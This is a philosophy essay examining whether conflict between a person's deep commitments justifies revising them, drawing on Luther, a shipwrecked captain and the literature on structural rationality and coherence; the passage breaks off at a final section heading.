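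The best solution is probably to treat each "must" and "cannot" as relative to a project. The vow requires Luther to recant and the theses rule it out, much as one country's law may require what another's forbids. These claims are consistent, and they require no change to the logic of "ought". This solution also fits the fact that an agent typically discovers practical necessity at the end of deliberation. If Luther had considered everything and concluded that he must recant, he could hardly also have concluded that he was incapable of it. But his two projects can impose these opposite requirements before he reaches any conclusion.

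On this reading, Steinberg overstates the point in writing that such projects contradict one another. Luther cannot meet the demands of both, but that does not settle whether anything is wrong with the projects themselves.

### Bad luck and inconsistency

The American philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus answered a similar question about moral principles in "Moral Dilemmas and Consistency" (1980). According to PhilArchive's summary, she argued that moral dilemmas are real but do not come from inconsistent principles. She defined a set of rules as consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all the circumstances that arise there.

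A criminal defence attorney has a duty to keep her client's confidences and a duty to be candid with the court, which includes telling it if her client commits perjury. These duties often conflict. They are still consistent, because attorneys could always fulfil both in a world where clients never committed perjury. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, their consistency doesn't help an attorney whose client has just lied under oath.

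Marcus's definition concerns rules, but we can extend it to projects by treating a project's demands as rules. Luther's vow and theses are then consistent, since his superior might never have ordered him to recant, or the Pope might have agreed with him about indulgences. The captain's two projects are also consistent, because most captains never have to choose between their passengers and a drowning daughter. A clash caused by bad luck, however terrible, does not make two projects inconsistent.

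But Marcus's test is very easy to pass. Rules fail it only if they would conflict however the world turned out, as a vow to speak every day and a vow never to speak would. Suppose a household has two rules: never open the kitchen window, and open it whenever the telephone rings. These rules are consistent, because there could be a world without telephones, but anyone living by them in a house with a telephone would have to break one whenever it rang. Passing the test therefore shows little about how well two projects fit together in someone's actual life.

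Steinberg uses "conflict" and "incoherence" interchangeably, and describes the exception to the rule about rewards as an exception for coherence. But on Marcus's definition, the two may be different. A captain with consistent projects can still be in conflict, and it would be strange to call him incoherent because of a shipwreck. Patricia Marino also separates the two ideas in *Moral Coherence and Principle Pluralism* (2014). She defends a minimal conception of coherence that centres on consistency, and argues against the view that consistent principles have to avoid conflict. We therefore need a separate argument to show that conflict alone gives the captain any reason to revise a project.

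### Conflicts in principle and by circumstance

*On essentially conflicting desires* (Marino, 2009) distinguishes essential conflicts between desires from contingent ones. Marino is responding to the view that inconsistent desires are irrational or otherwise bad for a person. On that view, someone who seems to want both *a* and not-*a* either really wants one aspect of *a* and a different aspect of not-*a*, or has inappropriate desires. Marino argues that the relevant kind of inconsistency depends on whether all the desires can be fulfilled, not on whether they have the form "*a* and not-*a*".

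Feldman and Hazlett's *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution* discusses an example of Frank Jackson's in which the conflict looks contingent. You would like some wine with dinner, but if you drink it you will not be able to mark a set of exercises afterwards. Jackson thinks your desires do not really conflict. On his view, you would rather mark the exercises than drink the wine, and your liking for wine shows only that you would prefer an evening with wine to the same evening without it. Whether or not he is right, you could do both if alcohol affected you less.

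Feldman and Hazlett contrast this with someone who both wants to have a child and wants not to. She would love to raise a child, but she also wants to sleep through the night and worries about the life a child would have. She cannot decide whether having one would be better. If she truly wants both, no stroke of luck could fulfil both desires, since she will either have a child or not. A generous grandmother might remove one of her reasons for not wanting a child, but that would change what she wants rather than fulfil it.

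Logi Gunnarsson's *In Defense of Ambivalence and Alienation* (2014) distinguishes the two kinds of conflict differently. He counts a conflict as inherent if one course of action promotes certain values and the other undermines the promotion of those same values. His example comes from the film *Donnie Brasco*, about an FBI agent who infiltrates the Mafia and comes to value his life there. Gunnarsson imagines that the agent wants both lives and cannot decide between them. As an FBI agent he would promote justice, and as a criminal he would work against it. The conflict between wanting to be a physicist and wanting to be a dancer is not inherent, because nothing in dancing undermines physics.

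How often two projects conflict is a separate question from why they conflict. The decision whether to have a child may involve an essential conflict but come only once, while the attorney's circumstantial conflict returns with every client who lies in court. If Luther's superior ordered him once to recant, Luther would face the conflict once, though with lasting consequences. He would face a conflict every week if his superior instead ordered him to preach in favour of indulgences every Sunday, even though his vow and his theses would be the same.

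A conflict caused by circumstances that never change can be as hard to live with as a conflict in principle. This gives some support to Marino's claim that essential conflicts are common and no worse for a person than contingent ones. It also means that we cannot tell how much of someone's life a conflict will take up just from knowing that it is circumstantial.

### Sartre's student and the Christian revolutionary

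The best-known example of such a conflict comes from Jean-Paul Sartre. A student's brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and the student wanted to avenge him and fight forces he thought evil. But his mother lived with him, and he was her only consolation. Sartre describes him as torn between two kinds of morality. Staying with his mother would help only one person, but he could be sure of doing her some good. The war was a much larger cause, but he might make no difference to it.

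Another case comes from the philosopher Per Bauhn, who based it on a priest in Graham Greene's novel *The Honorary Consul*. In van Gils's version, a woman who grew up as a Christian meets revolutionaries in early adulthood and comes to identify with their cause as well. Her faith forbids killing, but the revolution requires her to use violence when needed social reforms can't be achieved without it.

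Applying the four definitions to these cases gives different results.

| | Steinberg | Marcus | Marino | Gunnarsson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sartre's student** | Conflict only if he must go and cannot leave her | Consistent | Contingent | Contingent |
| **Christian revolutionary** | Conflict once the cause requires a killing | Consistent | Contingent, unless she wants armed struggle for its own sake | Probably inherent |

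On Marcus's view, the commitments are consistent in both cases, because the war might never have happened and governments might grant reforms before anyone takes up arms. The revolutionary's politics require violence only *when necessary*, and it might never be necessary. Marino's test gives a similar answer if she wants only the reforms. If she also wants to take part in an armed uprising, peaceful reform would leave that desire unfulfilled, and if the uprising she wants to join involves killing, no possible course of events could satisfy both her faith and her politics.

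Only the revolutionary's conflict seems inherent on Gunnarsson's definition, even though she may be lucky enough never to face it. The student cannot do both things because the fighting is far away. If he could join a resistance group in his own street, he might fight and still come home each evening. But when the revolutionary kills for the cause, she acts against the very thing her faith tells her to protect, and moving the revolution closer to home would not change that.

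Her case also fits Steinberg's definition, because one of her projects may require a killing that the other rules out. The student's case fits less well. His desire to fight might make leaving necessary, and his devotion to his mother might make it impossible, but Sartre says only that he is torn. A son who spends weeks seriously considering whether to leave his mother does not seem morally incapable of leaving her. He may have two very strong reasons and no way to rank them. If so, this famous example of a moral conflict is not a conflict in Steinberg's sense, and the exception for conflict would not cover him.

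## The argument that conflict justifies revising a project

Steinberg describes a conflict between two deep projects as a crisis that threatens a person's sense of self and forces her to reconsider them. But what forces someone to reconsider need not justify her in doing so. Insomnia, for example, can force a woman to go over her marriage at night without giving her any reason to. So Steinberg offers two further arguments that the conflict also justifies the person, from her own point of view, in reconsidering.

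### The overlooked reason

The first argument starts from the fact that projects give people reasons. In premises, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A project gives the person who holds it reasons to act, and makes some actions necessary and others unthinkable.
2. If project X makes an action necessary and project Y makes it impossible, then some fact that counts in favour of one project also counts against the other.
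3. That fact is an object-given reason against the other project.
4. A person who has only now discovered the conflict had missed this reason, or had not taken it seriously.
5. Someone who has missed a reason against one of her deepest commitments has a reason to work out where she went wrong.
6. So discovering the conflict justifies her in reconsidering X or Y.

This fits Luther quite well. Suppose he keeps his vow of obedience because he thinks God guides the Church, and through it his superiors. If his theses are right, the Church has been badly wrong about indulgences, which is a reason to doubt that his superiors deserve unconditional obedience. He may have overlooked this until he was ordered to recant. Or the theses may be wrong, and he overlooked that his grounds for trusting the Church were also grounds for being less sure of his own reading of scripture.

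The captain whose daughter is drowning near his sinking ship has not obviously missed anything. He must stay because the passengers depend on him, but that is no reason against loving his daughter, and her danger is no reason against being a captain. He has learned only where the ship went down, so premise 2 seems false in his case, and his projects are still consistent in Marcus's sense.

A defender of premise 2 could answer that the captain has learned of a downside to his love for his daughter, since it can endanger other people's lives. That is a reason not to swim to her now, but it counts against the love itself only if he can expect such emergencies to keep happening, or if a single one is enough to condemn it. Ordinary shortages of time have downsides too, and nobody thinks a clash between a school play and a department outing reveals a mistake about parenthood.

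Premise 2 makes conflicting projects look like conflicting beliefs. Feldman and Warfield (2010), in *Disagreement*, discuss people who have the same evidence and equal ability but reach opposite conclusions, such as two weather forecasters who disagree about the weekend. At most one is right, so each might reasonably think that one of them has made a mistake, without knowing which. The captain cannot reason this way, because his two devotions can both be worth having. Feldman and Warfield point out that even the forecasters could both be entitled to keep their forecasts if the same evidence can justify more than one view, which philosophers still dispute.

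A smaller problem with premise 4 is that people often foresee the conflict. If a Christian joins a revolutionary movement knowing that it shoots people, she has not overlooked anything when it asks her to shoot someone. She may have good reasons to reconsider, but the argument does not supply one.

### Conflict as evidence

Even if the first argument works for Luther, it is still unclear what justifies him in changing anything. A bookkeeper who finds that two columns do not balance has a reason to check the entries. If she then discovers that she typed £540 for an invoice of £450, the invoice justifies correcting the figure, and would have done so even if she had checked it before adding up the columns. If she finds no error, the imbalance doesn't entitle her to alter figures just to make the totals agree.

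Conflict plays a similar role in the first argument. If Luther traces the clash to the Church's error about indulgences, that error justifies giving up his vow. He would have had the same reason even if his superior had never given him an order. His change of mind then needs no exception to the rule about rewards, because that rule covers only state-given reasons and his reason is object-given.

Steinberg can accept much of this. He says that discovering a conflict is a state-given reason in the sense that it gives a person a reason to find out where she went wrong, and finding out is an action. In a footnote, he makes a similar point about friendship. A terrible discovery about a close friend is an object-given reason to change your attitude to him, but it is also a reason to look for more evidence about his character. Hieronymi uses the term "managerial" for this sort of control, in which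 you act on your own attitude, much as the bookkeeper goes back to her files.

But if conflict matters as a sign of an overlooked reason, it can hardly be the only state-given reason that matters. Suppose Luther's most trusted friend tells him, without saying more, that he has overlooked a passage in scripture. This surely justifies Luther in taking another look. The friend's remark, like the conflict, is a sign of an overlooked reason. If such signs count as state-given reasons, then conflict is not the only state-given reason that matters. If they count as object-given, then conflict is not an exception that needs explaining.

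### Commitments that rule out their own revision

Steinberg's second argument shares its opening premises with his argument against rewards, but here the important part is what a rival project can do.

1. A project that a person holds as part of who she is structures her deliberation.
2. It can do this only if it makes it irrational, in her own eyes, to reopen the question of whether to hold it. (Steinberg calls this self-prescription.)
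3. A project's self-prescription undermines any state-given reason to reconsider it that does not come from another such project.
4. A second project of this kind also structures her deliberation, and prescribes its own retention in the same way.
5. So the second project can outweigh the self-prescription of the first, and nothing else state-given can.
6. So conflict between two such projects can justify reconsidering or revising one of them, and no other state-given reason can.

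Steinberg uses "undermine" and "outweigh" for different relations. A witness's testimony is undermined if you learn that she was abroad on the night of the crime, because it then stops counting. If a second witness contradicts her, her testimony still counts, but it may be outweighed. On this argument, the Emperor's fortune is like the testimony of the witness who was abroad, and Luther's vow is like the testimony of the second witness.

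### What immodesty adds

Steinberg compares self-prescription to immodesty, a term from David Lewis's *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971). By an inductive method, Lewis means a systematic way of letting evidence determine how strongly you believe things. You would like to use the most accurate method, but you need a method to estimate which one that is. Lewis compares this to consumer magazines that rank consumer magazines. A reader would have to pick a magazine before she could look up which one to pick.

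Let E_C(*D*) be the accuracy that method *C* leads you to expect of method *D*, given your evidence. Then *C* is immodest if and only if

E_C(*C*) ≥ E_C(*D*) for every rival *D*.

For example, suppose that *C* gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and *D* gives 90%. We can score each forecast by its squared distance from the truth, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, so that a lower score is better. The expected score, calculated with *C*'s probabilities, is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 for *C* and 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25 for *D*, so *C* does better by its own probabilities. If we score by plain distance instead, the expected scores are 0.42 for *C* and 0.34 for *D*, so *C*'s own probabilities support switching to *D*. Whether a method is immodest therefore depends partly on how we measure accuracy.

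Lewis argued that you can keep trusting a method only if it is immodest, because trusting a method that recommends another would mean switching to the other. In a later note, *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty*, he again describes immodesty as a condition of stable trust. Steinberg has a similar thought, that a commitment would be too easy to drop if it did not count against its own reconsideration.

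But Lewis also thought that immodesty is easy to achieve. A fortune-teller can look into her crystal ball to find out whether crystal balls are reliable, and see the answer "Yes". He concluded that immodesty is necessary for an adequate method but not sufficient, and that immodest methods "must compete among themselves on other grounds".

One of his results shows how bad an immodest method can be. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had described a family of methods that differ only in a number λ, which measures how cautiously they learn. If you have seen *s* things, of which *n* were of a certain kind, and there are *k* kinds, the probability that the next thing is of that kind is

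(*n* + λ/*k*) / (*s* + λ).

Lewis proved that exactly one method in the family is immodest on any given sample, if we measure accuracy as Carnap did. When everything in the sample is of one kind, that method is the one with λ = 0. Suppose you draw one ball from an urn of red and white balls, and it is red. With λ = 2, the probability that the next is red is 2/3. With λ = 0 it is 1, so anyone who uses the only immodest method will be certain after seeing a single ball. Lewis responded by looking for other methods or another measure of accuracy, and kept the requirement of immodesty.

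The same problem arises for projects. A cult may forbid its members to question their membership, while a friendship usually leaves people free to question it. If the strength of a self-prescription decided which project outweighed the other, devotion to the cult would outweigh the friendship. Steinberg does not say that this strength is decisive, but then the other grounds on which projects compete need to be explained.

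Steinberg also cites Elga (2007), *How to disagree about how to disagree*. Elga imagines that *Consumer Reports* tells readers to buy only toaster X and to follow a rival magazine, which recommends buying only toaster Y, so no reader can follow all of its advice. Elga infers that a fundamental policy, rule or method is consistent only if it is "dogmatic with respect to its own correctness".

Littlejohn (2019) notes in *Should we be dogmatically conciliatory?* that Elga and Lewis are concerned with different properties. Lewis was interested in methods that lead you to expect them to be at least as accurate as any rival, while Elga worries about methods that require you to prefer a rival.

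Neither property is as strong as premise 2. Elga's argument rules out a pacifism that includes advice to stop being a pacifist, but it doesn't require pacifism to include any advice about itself, just as a magazine can consistently rate toasters and never rate magazines. An inductive method covers every possible course of experience, including evidence about inductive methods, so it must also cover its own correctness. A chemist's pacifism forbids her to build weapons, but it may not cover how often she should wonder whether pacifism is right. Lewis's original definition also allows ties, so an immodest method can give no reason against switching to an equally good rival, whereas premise 2 requires a reason against even considering the switch.

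Littlejohn's defence of conciliatory views raises a further problem for premise 2. On a conciliatory view, you should suspend judgement when an equally informed and able person disagrees with you. If such a person rejects the conciliatory view itself, you should suspend judgement about that too. Littlejohn argues that you could do so and still suspend judgement about politics or the weather whenever you met with disagreement. Likewise, the chemist could spend a month unsure whether pacifism is right and still throw away every letter from the weapons plant. Her commitment would limit what she did even though she had reopened the question.

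Elga anticipated this kind of reply. He holds that how you respond to evidence should change as your confidence in a method changes. If the same is true of projects, the chemist's doubts should eventually affect what she does with the letters. Littlejohn distinguishes two readings of the principle. On the narrow reading, anyone who loses confidence in a method ought to change how she proceeds. On the wide reading, she ought not to both lose confidence and proceed as before, and she can comply by regaining her confidence. So the wide reading allows the chemist to settle her doubts in favour of pacifism without ever taking the job. This reduces premise 2 to the weaker but more believable claim that she cannot hold pacifism as part of who she is and also reopen the question for just anything that comes along.

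### Two self-prescriptions

Even if every deep project requires a person to keep it, it is hard to see how a conflict between two of them could justify giving one up. Suppose you work for two cafés, each with a contract that forbids you to quit before Christmas, and both schedule you for Saturday lunch. You will have to miss one of the shifts, but the clash doesn't release you from either contract.

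In Steinberg's conflicts, too, project X requires a person to do A and to keep X, while project Y forbids A and requires the person to keep Y. The projects conflict over A, but the person can keep both. To outweigh X's requirement to keep X, Y would have to require dropping X, and Steinberg's definition of conflict doesn't guarantee that it does. Some projects do require this. A man devoted to his fiancée and to a monastic life cannot keep both commitments, because monastic life rules out marriage. But the captain's love for his daughter only requires him to leave the ship, and he could be a captain again next week.

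Suppose we set this aside and treat the two self-prescriptions as opposed. If one is stronger, it outweighs the other, so a conflict can justify revising the shallower commitment but never the deeper one. If they are equally strong, neither outweighs the other, so the person who is most torn would have no justification for reconsidering either commitment.

Deadlock between the projects would favour inaction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people can suspend judgement about a claim, but that doing so about an action comes to much the same as not acting. A doctor who spends days wondering whether to operate has in effect decided not to. If Luther cannot decide whether to obey the order to recant, he has not recanted, and his theses prevail for the time being. This is because they forbid recanting and the vow requires it, not because they are the deeper commitment.

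Steinberg might avoid the deadlock by saying that self-prescriptions lapse when they conflict, so that neither has to outweigh the other. Suppose a clerk has two managers, each of whom has told her never to query an instruction. If one tells her to post a letter and the other tells her not to, it would be silly for her to stay silent, because the ban on queries was meant to keep the office running and it no longer does. Similarly, the point of not reopening a deep commitment is to let it structure deliberation. When two such commitments conflict, they cannot do this, so it seems reasonable to reopen them.

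This is probably the best version of the second argument, but it creates a new difficulty. If the self-prescriptions of Luther's vow and theses have lapsed, nothing undermines the Emperor's fortune as a reason any more, and Luther could choose which to give up on the basis of the money. A self-prescription that was merely outweighed would stay in force and could go on undermining that reason, but outweighing does not help with ties. Steinberg needs a further premise, perhaps that a self-prescription lapses only as far as the conflict makes necessary. For example, the clerk may ask which instruction to follow, but she may not take £50 from a passer-by to post the letter. That premise is plausible, but it does not follow from the idea of structuring deliberation.

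Removing an obstacle to doing something also does not give you a reason to do it. If a doctor tells you that your ankle has healed and you may run again, you do not yet have a reason to run. Likewise, if Y cancels X's ban on reconsidering, you still need a reason to give X up. Luther's could be the overlooked reason from the first argument, but the captain may have none.

A project could also require a person to keep it when it conflicts with another project. Traditional marriage vows, for example, include a promise to give up rival attachments ("forsaking all others"). If deep commitments must resist reconsideration to be stable, a commitment that also resisted it in cases of conflict would be more stable, and by this reasoning all deep commitments should do so. Since Steinberg allows for imperfect stability, he has to explain why a rival project can justify reconsidering a commitment when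 the offer of a fortune cannot.

The natural explanation is that the rival project is also part of who the person is. If Luther rethinks his theses because of his vow, he is judging one of his commitments by another, whereas if he rethinks them because of the fortune, he is judging a commitment by something outside his commitments. This explanation seems right, but it doesn't rely on self-prescription. Someone could accept it and still think that commitments are open to reflection at any time.

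### Reconsidering, revising and the word "only"

Steinberg's conclusion combines three claims of increasing strength, and the two arguments support them to different degrees.

| | The overlooked reason | Self-prescription |
|---|---|---|
| **Conflict can justify reconsidering a project** | Yes, when the conflict is a sign that the person may have missed something | Yes, if self-prescriptions lapse when two projects give opposite answers |
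| **Conflict can justify revising a project** | Only through the reason she finds | Only if one project requires dropping the other and outweighs it |
| **No other state-given reason can justify either** | No | Only if premises 2 and 3 are true in full strength |

The claim that conflict justifies reconsidering a commitment is fairly secure. Deep commitments matter so much that even a small chance of having overlooked something is worth an evening's thought. Once everyone is ashore, the captain could ask himself whether he ought to be at sea, and decide that he ought. He would still have been right to ask, just as a bookkeeper is right to check her entries even if she finds no mistakes.

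The claim that conflict is the *only* such reason is the least secure, and Steinberg qualifies it in a footnote. He suggests separating state-given reasons that benefit the object of a commitment from other state-given reasons, and he thinks people can act on the former without losing their integrity. So the exclusion is best read as covering incentives unrelated to the person's commitments.

Steinberg's view still seems too broad. Suppose a campaigner's doctor tells her that caring so much about the cause is damaging her heart. That is a fact about having the commitment, and it doesn't make the cause less worthy. On Steinberg's view, it could justify her in caring less only if it brought the cause into conflict with something else she held as deeply, such as raising her children. Most people have another commitment like that, but a campaigner without one would have no justification, in her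 own eyes, for caring a little less to save her own life. It is hard to believe that integrity requires this.

### Changing "only because of coherence"

If Luther gives up his vow after being ordered to recant, he could say that he changed only because his commitments clashed. In one sense this may be true, since nobody paid him and nothing else about having the vow moved him, and that is enough to show that he was not bought.

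But coherence cannot be his reason for giving up the vow rather than the theses, because giving up either would have ended the conflict. Suppose his superior had withdrawn the order the next morning. If he would still have had a reason to give up the vow, because he now saw that the Church was unreliable, then the conflict drew his attention to a reason that did not depend on the conflict.

Suppose instead that everybody survives the wreck, and the captain leaves the sea anyway because he never again wants to have to abandon either his passengers or his daughter. He has discovered nothing wrong with being a captain, and he would have stayed if he had been sure that his commitments to them could never clash again. He leaves because of the conflict itself, and his decision does not seem unreasonable. Neither of Steinberg's arguments explains why it would be justified, unless the coherence of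 a person's commitments is itself a reason to change them.

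## Whether coherence is itself a reason

Philosophers have asked a similar question about beliefs and intentions. Suppose Anna intends to go to her sister's wedding in Oslo and also intends to run a marathon in Lisbon that day, though she believes she cannot do both. Anna is structurally irrational, which means that her attitudes do not fit together, whatever they are about. In *Structural Rationality*, Kiesewetter and Worsnip contrast this with substantive irrationality, a failure to respond to reasons. Someone who bets her life savings on a horse may have attitudes that fit together, but she has strong reasons not to make the bet.

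If anything justified the captain in leaving the sea, it was a similar lack of fit between his commitments to his passengers and to his daughter. Many philosophers think structural rationality depends only on what is in a person's mind, so it also suits the question of what is justified in that person's own eyes.

### Wide and narrow scope

Let I(A) mean that an agent intends A, I(B) that she intends B, and N that she believes she cannot do both. R(…) means that rationality requires whatever is in the brackets. There are two ways to write the requirement that Anna violates.

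- Wide scope: R(not [I(A) and I(B) and N]).
- Narrow scope: if I(A) and N, then R(not I(B)).

On the wide-scope version, Anna must not hold all three attitudes together. She can comply by giving up the wedding or the race, or by giving up her belief if she learns that the race is really on Sunday. The requirement does not favour any of these changes. On the narrow-scope version, her intention to go to the wedding and her belief about the dates together mean that she must drop the race. But any argument for this also supports the opposite conclusion, that she must drop the wedding because she intends to run. Anna would then have to cancel both trips, although cancelling one would be enough.

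We would need a further principle to derive a requirement to drop the race from the wide-scope requirement: if *p* is true, and rationality requires that *q* if *p*, then rationality requires *q*. Kiesewetter and Worsnip call this factual detachment and report that most philosophers reject it. Without it, we could never derive from the wide-scope requirement that Luther must give up his vow rather than his theses, even if the requirement applied to them.

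Niko Kolodny, one of the main sceptics about coherence, thinks the choice between the two versions matters less than it seems. If Anna cancels the wedding, she satisfies the wide-scope requirement, and the narrow-scope requirement to drop the race stops applying to her, so she no longer violates either one. In *State or Process Requirements?*, Kolodny (2007) argues that scope matters more for requirements on how people change their minds.

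Suppose you believe you ought to apologise to a colleague but don't intend to. It seems fine to form the intention because of the belief, and much less reasonable to drop the belief just because you don't feel like apologising. Defenders of wide scope can agree, since they can add separate rules about which attitudes people may base on which others. The Luther case needs a rule like this. If Luther stopped believing his theses only because they were awkward for a monk under orders, his attitudes might fit together again, but he would be guilty of wishful thinking.

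### Bootstrapping

Suppose an heir intends to poison his aunt at lunch and to take her to the seaside that morning, but knows he can't do both. On the narrow-scope version, because he intends the murder, rationality requires him to drop the trip. If people always have a reason to do what rationality requires, he has given himself a reason to drop the trip by planning a murder. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. This is partly why Michael Bratman and the philosopher John Broome prefer the wide-scope version, which the heir can also satisfy by dropping the murder.

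Joseph Raz argued in "The Myth of Instrumental Rationality" (2005) that wide scope does not solve the problem. He was criticizing the requirement to intend the means to one's ends, but his argument also applies here. Raz held, roughly, that if you have a reason to do something, you also have a reason to take any step that helps you do it. If the heir has a reason to make his intentions consistent, he has a reason to drop the trip, because dropping it would make them consistent. Broome and others reject Raz's principle, at least in its fully general form.

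A weaker principle also creates a problem. Setiya (2007) assumes only that a reason to do something is a reason to take the steps *necessary* for it. If the heir cannot give up his intention to murder, he can be consistent only by dropping the trip, so he has a reason to drop it after all.

This version is especially worrying for deep commitments, since people cannot lose them at will. Suppose a woman belongs to a cult that tells her to shun her oldest friend, and she could not stop believing in the cult if she tried. If she has a reason to make her commitments cohere, she has a reason to give up her friend, but only because she cannot stop believing in the cult.

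According to Kiesewetter and Worsnip, Bratman replies that we have reason to be coherent because governing oneself is valuable, and that this reason does not apply to someone who is psychologically unable to change her attitudes. This reply protects the friend. But it also means that a person who can give up neither of two conflicting commitments has no reason of this sort to give up either. Many of Steinberg's conflicts may be like this, at least until the person finds a way to work on herself.

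### Why be coherent?

The bootstrapping arguments show that a reason to be coherent would have strange consequences. In "Why Be Rational?" (2005), Kolodny asked what that reason could be. Korsgaard's answer is that coherence is necessary for being an agent at all, and others have suggested that it makes people intelligible to one another. Such an answer has to show that coherence always serves the further goal and that people always have a reason to pursue that goal. Kiesewetter and Worsnip judge that no existing proposal has clearly shown both.

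Kolodny also doubts that such a reason could have any place in deliberation. When you wonder whether it will rain, you look at the sky, and you don't ask which answer best fits your other beliefs. Coherence with your other attitudes seems to be the wrong kind of reason for holding an attitude, as a prize for holding it would be. This is awkward for Steinberg's exception, because it makes the coherence of Luther's commitments the same kind of reason as the Emperor's fortune.

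A related charge is that caring about coherence for its own sake is fetishistic. The captain could have ended his conflict either by leaving the sea or by ceasing to love his daughter. If he cared only about coherence, he would have no preference between these, and he might well have chosen to stop loving her to keep his ship. That idea would surely horrify him. It seems more likely that he wants never again to leave his daughter, or a ship full of passengers, to drown, and sees quitting the sea as the only decent way to ensure that.

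Southwood, in *Vindicating the normativity of rationality*, rejects the demand for an independent reason. He compares it to the question "Why be moral?", which H. A. Prichard thought rested on a mistake. Someone who asks what she would get out of keeping her promises has misunderstood what a promise is, and on Southwood's view, someone who asks for a further justification for being rational makes a similar mistake. Critics reply that coherence is not as obviously worth caring about as morality. The captain's two ways out of the conflict seem to support the critics, since they differ in an obvious way that has nothing to do with coherence.

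### Incoherence as a sign of a mistake

If there is no reason to be coherent as such, we still need to explain why Anna seems to have gone wrong. Kolodny's "Why Be Disposed to Be Coherent?" calls it a myth that our beliefs and intentions are subject to requirements of formal coherence as such. Kolodny's "How Does Coherence Matter?" (2007) presents one of several views that explain what is wrong with incoherence by other failings. The evidence can never support both a claim and its negation, so anyone who believes both has made a mistake about the evidence, and the contradiction is not a further mistake. Steinberg's argument about the overlooked reason has much the same structure.

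The usual objection comes from cases in which each attitude is reasonable by itself but the combination is irrational. Suppose you have enough reason to go to the supermarket but could just as reasonably stay at home, and you know that to get there you must get on your bike now. You can reasonably intend to go, and you should believe that getting there requires getting on the bike. You can also reasonably have no intention of getting on it, since nothing requires you to go out.

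The captain's case is similar, because it was reasonable for him to love his daughter and also reasonable to be a captain. Kiesewetter answers the objection with Bratman's point that intentions guide how people use their time and money. Someone who keeps an intention she will not carry out is liable to waste both, as Anna will if she buys two non-refundable plane tickets. But the captain wasted nothing in all the years he spent loving his daughter and commanding ships. So although this explanation works well for plans, it does not show that anything was wrong with his commitments.

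Kolodny's earlier transparency account tries to explain why rational requirements seem to have authority. On this account, you are rationally required to have an attitude when you believe you have conclusive reason to have it, so the requirement seems to you to come with a reason. Critics object that we also call *other* people irrational, and that their beliefs about their reasons cannot explain why this sounds like a criticism. The objection matters less here, because the question is what is justified from Luther's own point of view. If he believes he has conclusive reason to break his vow, keeping it will seem to him a mistake.

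A more serious problem is that Anna is irrational even if she has no belief about which trip she has conclusive reason to make. The transparency account also does not help a Luther who has no idea whether to give up the vow or the theses. It explains how he could be justified once he has made up his mind about the reasons, but by then he is not relying on the conflict.

### What makes attitudes clash

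Broome thinks rational requirements are genuine, but allows that we may have no reason to satisfy them. In *What is (in)coherence?*, Worsnip compares this position to a possible view of Victorian etiquette. You can be right or wrong about whether etiquette required leaving a calling card, even if you have no reason to leave one. But people invented etiquette, and it's hard to believe they also invented the requirement not to contradict themselves. Broome has no general method for identifying rational requirements, and says he is "forced to appeal largely to our intuitions".

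Worsnip tries to do better by counting a set of attitudes as incoherent if having them involves being disposed to give up at least one once you know, clearly and without self-deception, that you have them all. Suppose you intend to tell a friend that her partner is cheating on her, and you know that you can do so only by phoning her today. You might avoid thinking about what you intend and what you know together, and so never form an intention to phone. But if you say, "I absolutely intend to tell her, I can only do it by phoning today, and I have no intention of phoning", you sound as if you are joking. If you mean it, you don't really intend to tell her, though you may wish that you would.

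This explains why intentions differ from wishes and desires. You can wish for something while knowing you will do nothing about it. For the same reason, if you are having fun at a party but have to be up early, there is nothing wrong with *wanting* both to stay and to leave, but there is something wrong with *intending* to do both.

*Coherence as Joint Satisfiability* (Fullhart and Martinez, 2023) argues that Worsnip has the explanation backwards. People who notice that they hold contradictory beliefs reason their way out of the contradiction, rather than just finding that one belief fades. Presumably they do so because they see that the beliefs are incoherent. If so, the incoherence explains the disposition to give something up, and Worsnip cannot use the disposition to explain the incoherence.

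Fullhart and Martinez start instead from the idea that attitudes can fit the world. A belief fits if it is true, and an intention fits if the person carries it out. Let *P* be a description of some of a person's attitudes, including attitudes that she lacks. Then *P* is coherent if and only if there is a logically possible world *w* such that

1. every attitude in *P* fits *w*, and
2. *P* is still a correct description of the person's mind in *w*.

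Anna fails condition 1 because there is no possible world where she makes both trips and is right that she can't. Condition 2 deals with missing attitudes. Suppose you intend to officiate at a friend's wedding and believe you can't unless you now intend to get ordained, but you don't intend to. In any world where you officiate and your belief is true, you intend to get ordained, so you no longer have the combination of attitudes just described.

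### Whether projects are more like intentions or desires

None of these accounts mentions projects, so it matters whether a deep commitment is more like an intention or more like a desire. Like an intention, a deep commitment settles questions about what to do and leads to action. A father who wished his daughter well but never did anything about it would not be devoted to her. But like a desire, a deep commitment can survive a decision not to act on it. If the captain decides to stay aboard, he can no longer intend to swim to his daughter, but he still loves her, and may well grieve for the rest of his life because of it.

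A commitment is probably best understood as a lasting source of intentions. Rationality then requires the captain not to intend both to stay and to swim while believing he can't do both. He can meet that requirement without changing either project, just as Anna can cancel the race without giving up running.

Worsnip's test supports this. The captain could sincerely say, "I am devoted to my daughter and to my passengers, and one day I may have to fail one of them," without being confused about what devotion is. But if he said, "I intend to stay aboard, I intend to swim to her, and I know I can't do both," we would think he was no longer thinking clearly.

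The result is less clear on Fullhart and Martinez's account, because it depends on how we describe his projects. If he is devoted to the safety of his passengers and his daughter, there is a world where he cannot both stay and swim, as he believes, but they are all safe because a fishing boat picks her up. But if his projects are *never to leave the ship before his passengers do* and *always to go to his daughter when she is in danger*, there is no world where he fulfills both and his beliefs about the wreck are true.

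Fullhart and Martinez suggest another way to treat conflicting desires that might help. Perhaps a desire fits the world when its object really is desirable. Leaving a party to get some sleep and staying to have fun can both be desirable, and the desires to leave and to stay clash only if each is a desire to do so *all things considered*. Likewise, staying aboard can be good for the passengers and swimming ashore with his daughter can be good for her, so the captain's commitments are coherent as long as neither includes the thought that it should always come first.

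Some projects, however, include a plan for a whole life. A man who intends both to marry his fiancée and to become a monk has conflicting intentions as well as conflicting loves, and if he knows that monks cannot marry, rationality requires him to drop one of the plans. The case of the Christian revolutionary is less obvious. Suppose she intends never to kill anyone and also intends to do whatever the revolution needs. These intentions are consistent until she comes to believe that the revolution needs a killing, so a new belief could make her irrational without any change in her commitments.

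### Refining commitments and keeping them

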